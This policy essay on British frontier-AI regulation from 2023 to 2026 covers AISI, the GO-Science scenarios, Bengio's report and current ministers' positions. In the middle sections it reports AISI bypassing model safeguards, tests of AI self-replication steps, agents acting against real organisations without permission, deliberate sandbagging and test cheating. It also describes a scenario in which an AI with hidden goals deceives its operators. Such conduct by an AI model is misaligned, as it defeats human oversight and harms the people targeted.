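Those safeguards have improved unevenly. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past one model's refusals on biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They have still found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested, and defences against other kinds of misuse are often much weaker.

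DSIT's statement that no system could survive and copy itself on the internet is less out of date than its remarks about agents. AISI tests models on smaller tasks that this would require, such as buying computing power or passing a financial service's identity checks. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computers but poor at copying themselves onto the machines and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted. Those results are from 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

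AI agents have since exceeded their instructions outside experiments designed to make them do so. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical paper as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, so the incident is poor evidence of how ordinary products behave. *Fortune* reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026) that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. None of these incidents amounts to loss of control as DSIT described it.

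### The 2023 scenarios and their revision

The AGI dates in the table cannot be checked against events because a range from 2025 to "never" excludes almost nothing. No outcome can refute any single GO-Science scenario either, because the scenarios have no probabilities attached. But GO-Science meant the set to cover the plausible range for 2030, so it can be checked by whether events have stayed within that range.

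| 2023 scenario | Its picture of 2030 | What GO-Science did with it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers surprise everyone with highly autonomous agents, and serious misuse follows | Merged it into "Take-Off" |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems automate jobs in some sectors, and the public turns against them | Became "Transformation Economy" |
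| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers offer moderately capable AI, and fraud and impersonation overwhelm the authorities | Became "Open Frontier" |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company releases what it calls an AGI, which passes its safety checks but may be able to evade them | Became "Take-Off" |
| AI Disappoints | AI improves little, and investors move on to other technologies | Became "Slow Burn" |

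"AI Disappoints" has been the least accurate scenario so far. In it, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030 and usually needs close supervision, but the agents METR tested in February 2026 were already well beyond that level. When GO-Science replaced the scenario, it wrote that AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". In "Slow Burn", the least advanced of the new scenarios, progress stalls after 2028 and the economy gains little, yet AI writes nearly all code.

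Other details were more accurate. In the "Wild West" scenario, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models, and China has since taken the lead in open models. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" correctly described agents arriving suddenly, but it placed the breakthrough in the late 2020s and attributed it to open-source developers. Capable agents came sooner, and the best of them ran on large companies' closed models. In the "Knife Edge" scenario, an AI knows that evaluators are testing it, so they cannot tell whether it is hiding something. By 2025 AISI had confirmed that models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, and that its detection methods became less accurate on complex tasks. It had not caught any model doing this unprompted. In July 2026, however, it reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

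GO-Science also added "Augmented Growth", a scenario with no counterpart in the 2023 set. In it, AI brings an economic boom, most people keep their jobs and allied countries agree on safety standards. GO-Science wanted the new set to give a more balanced picture.

The scores in the two editions are not directly comparable. GO-Science lowered the capability score of the "Wild West" scenario from 3 to 1 when it became "Open Frontier", but AI is far more capable in the new version. A score of 1 now means slow progress from AI's 2026 level, which is well above its 2023 level.

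The safety score of the "Knife Edge" scenario fell from 4 to 1 when it was merged with "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and became "Take-Off". GO-Science said that the new score reflected the scenario's themes more accurately and that "Unpredictable Advanced AI" already had a score of 1. Neither reason was a finding that AI had become much less safe. The story also changed. In the 2023 version, the system had passed the agreed checks and people worried about what it might do. In "Take-Off", it has acquired hidden goals during training, deceives its operators and controls critical systems.

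The new range of projections may become outdated at least as quickly as the old one. In the "Slow Burn" scenario, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture less than four months after GO-Science published that description.

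## Whether Britain was right to study first and legislate later

In his speech of 26 October 2023, Sunak gave two reasons for not rushing to regulate AI. His government believed in innovation and would "always have a presumption to encourage it", and he did not see how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". More research could weaken the second reason but not the first. Sunak did not say which reason would count for more once scientists understood AI better.

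Sunak still wanted outside checks on the companies. He said that only AI developers were testing whether AI was safe, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He had already put £100 million into a government taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test new models for every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. He would also host the summit at Bletchley Park and propose "a truly global expert panel", modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

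In the long term, Sunak wanted governments and companies to work together to make sure AI systems were safe before release. But AISI would have no legal power to examine a model or block its release. It would depend on the "privileged access" that Sunak said the companies had given only to Britain.

Limited knowledge of frontier AI was a stronger reason to delay some kinds of law than others. DSIT had found no established standards for safety testing, so a 2023 law requiring models to pass a safety test could not have specified an agreed one. The European Union's experience had also shown that laws drafted early can leave gaps. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them later.

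A duty to tell the government about large training runs would not have required officials to know how the models work, and it would have given them some of the information they lacked. On 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order shows that a government could write such a rule in 2023, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before it could show much about the value of the reports.

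### What supporters of early law wanted

Some of Sunak's own party disagreed with him. In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Greg Clark, called for a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's legislative programme. The committee thought a bill would help Sunak's ambition to lead on AI governance. It warned that if Britain waited, other jurisdictions would write the rules, and those rules might become the default even if they were worse.

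In 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* made a case that doesn't depend on forecasts about frontier AI. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, had heard about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It called the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It also objected that developers had "far too much freedom" to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent the harm.

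Sunak's argument that Britain should understand AI before legislating is weak when applied to liability. A court can decide who should compensate a wrongly disciplined worker without knowing how a neural network represents the world. But a law that assigns liability after a harm would be less useful against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit might be impossible afterwards.

Those most worried about catastrophe wanted to restrict AI development itself. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), the government replied that this was not the right approach.

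Laws can take years to make, which is a good argument for starting early. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the Commission's first proposal. A British law begun on the day of Sunak's speech and made at the same pace would take effect in early 2028. The UK government gave a similar warning in Annex A, writing that if risky capabilities developed quickly, "mitigations could be outpaced". The time it takes to legislate is a better reason to prepare a law early than to adopt any particular rule, since a slow legislature may also be slow to correct a bad rule.

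### From a climate-style panel to Bengio's report

The Bletchley summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries present, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and on working together to understand them. A smaller group of governments and leading companies also agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release. Neither agreement was legally binding.

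The summit also produced a version of Sunak's expert panel. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair announced that Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of existing research. Academics would write it, representatives of the participating countries would advise them, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The review would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

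Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which can weaken the wording but makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. Bengio's writers had the final say over their text, so no government could weaken it, but governments weren't committed to it either.

| Edition | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024, before the Seoul summit | 75 experts reviewed general-purpose AI and its risks |
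| First full report | January 2025, before the Paris summit | 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| First key update | October 2025 | Covered gains from training models to reason step by step |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk |
| Second full report | February 2026, before the New Delhi summit | More than 100 experts contributed, and the United States withheld its support |

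One of Sunak's hopes for the panel was that a shared understanding of the risks would help countries act together. The American decision weakened that hope, especially because most of the leading developers are American, but it did not stop publication or change the findings.

The first full report, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, covered much of the same material as DSIT's discussion paper but arranged it differently. Bengio's team replaced the headings of societal harms, misuse and loss of control with malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, beside bias and unreliable products, which made it look less like a separate subject. Systemic risks included effects on jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment, and the danger that many organisations would depend on a few models. GO-Science had described that danger in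 Annex A as a single point of failure.

Both documents reported disagreement about loss of control without resolving it. Bengio's team described a wider spread of opinion than DSIT had. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The last group matters for policy because its members can support precautions without expecting a disaster.

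The 2025 report was also more independent than the discussion paper, on which outside experts could only comment. The experts who wrote the report had full control of its content, although the British government had chosen their chair and AISI housed the secretariat.

Several people worked on both the discussion paper and Bengio's 2025 report. Besides Bengio, they included Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid, who were senior advisers on the report. The report's glossary also defines frontier AI in words close to DSIT's. But the government did not mention the paper when it commissioned Bengio, and there is no record that the report grew out of it. The paper was a precursor in the sense that it did roughly the same job for one government that Bengio's team later did for many.

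Sunak had faced what Bengio's team called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm. The report could not recommend policies, so Bengio's team could not advise governments how to choose.

### AISI's change of name and the missing bill

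In February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation, Sunak's government wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate once understanding of the risks had matured. It did not say how anyone would know when that had happened.

Labour won the July 2024 election and promised in its first King's Speech to seek appropriate legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. Ministers then delayed the bill, and in June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that they wanted a broader one that also covered copyright.

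Britain's position abroad also changed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A few days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's programme was therefore narrower than the one Sunak had promised, and it left out some of the harms that the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the following year.

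Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. Because this was two years after the speech, it does not show why he opposed early regulation, but it is a reason for caution about anything he has said on the subject since. Praise from a political opponent is better evidence that the institute was worth founding. In the transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister credits Sunak with establishing it and calls it "a global asset".

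On 30 November 2026, Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. He quoted a letter in which AISI's leaders said that, although they were highly uncertain, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined.

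His response was mainly international. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
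- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and his office said the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing, cyber defences and protecting public services. But when MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government had no timetable for a dedicated law. The target date for the compact is the G20 summit in November 2027, although Burnham accepted that governments might need to start work on safeguards sooner.

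### From too little knowledge to too little power

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law on frontier AI. He feared that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called that same week for such tests to become the norm. Reynolds said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

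Sunak wanted to wait because Britain did not understand AI well enough, but Reynolds wants to wait because Britain has too little power over the companies that make it. More research could in principle have resolved Sunak's objection, but it cannot resolve Reynolds's, which AISI's success may even strengthen. Sunak founded the institute to prepare for good laws, but its early access to American models has become a reason not to legislate, because officials fear that a new regulator could end that access.

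Three years of study have not filled the original gap in knowledge either. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI's leaders told Burnham there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend. DSIT had said much the same in 2023. If Britain must fully understand AI before it legislates, it could wait indefinitely while the models become more capable.

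Reynolds's fear has some basis, since Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation there. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept selling their main models in the EU after its rules for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. This makes a withdrawal from Britain less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Britain is a much smaller market and companies would lose less by leaving it. Byrne thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

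Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave a different reason for not legislating. He suggested in autumn 2026 that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law prevented developers from training large models. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the claim to the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk a civil claim from the owners, which is not the same as a ban.

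Copyright law is also a poor tool for this purpose because it may not apply to training done abroad. Breese recounts that the picture agency Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A rule about what companies may sell to British customers would cover the frontier models that a rule about where they are trained would mostly miss, but it could lead to the withdrawal that Reynolds fears.

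### How British law measures up to Annex A

Paragraph 95 of Annex A is a convenient yardstick because it lists measures that governments could take beyond technical safeguards. Governments could require developers to report the training of large models, carry out safety assessments (for instance of whether people can contain a system or shut it down), and be transparent from development through to use. GO-Science presented these measures as possibilities without recommending them.

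In December 2026, UK law did not impose any of the three as a specific duty on frontier developers. Data protection, equality and consumer law still apply to businesses that use AI, and some of those laws require a degree of transparency. But AISI can test a new model before release only if its developer agrees.

The EU's AI Act comes close to all three. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and document their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report critical safety incidents. It does not require them to give notice of training runs.

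The nearest British equivalent is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 and Parliament had not passed a year later. It would toughen security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not require companies to tell the government when they begin to train a more dangerous model.

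In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks, and promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government tabled a new clause that could take the bill further. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026) criticised the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

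If Smith is right about the scope of the power the government sought in October, it is the kind of power over foreign companies that Reynolds argued against in December. The two positions are compatible only if ministers mean to use the power after an incident rather than to impose conditions on a model's release. Used that way, it would help investigators but do little to stop a dangerous model from reaching the market.

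GO-Science also warned in Annex A that oversight would have "much more limited impact" if it applied in only a few jurisdictions and countries did not cooperate. This warning supports Burnham's effort to reach a G20 agreement. It is a weaker argument against national law now that the EU and California have rules, because Britain would be joining them and could ask for reports that the companies already have to prepare.

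On the evidence so far, Sunak was right not to write detailed safety standards in 2023, when nobody knew how to test for them. He had much less reason for not requiring developers to report large training runs. The case for waiting has since weakened, because other governments have written rules that Britain could copy or improve.

### What would settle the question

Nobody can know what would have happened if Britain had had a reporting law since 2023. Its current reliance on voluntary access is easier to test, because it can be compared with the legal duties that the EU and California place on the same companies.

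AISI could publish, for each major release, whether it saw the model beforehand, how long it had, what it objected to and what the company changed. If companies regularly gave AISI enough time and fixed the problems it found, a legal duty would add little. If they refused access or released models over serious objections, the voluntary system would have failed to do what Sunak intended. There is already some reason to doubt that companies will volunteer everything, since Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI for safety work.

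The European and Californian authorities could likewise show whether the reports they receive reveal dangers they would otherwise have missed. If the reports contain only what companies had already published, the case for copying those laws is weak.

Reynolds's objection depends on how companies respond to regulation. Release dates in Britain and the EU would show whether legal duties delay new models or keep them out of a market. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be a more direct test if Parliament passes it with the new clause. If American companies then keep giving AISI early access, ministers would find it much harder to argue that a law on frontier AI would drive them away.
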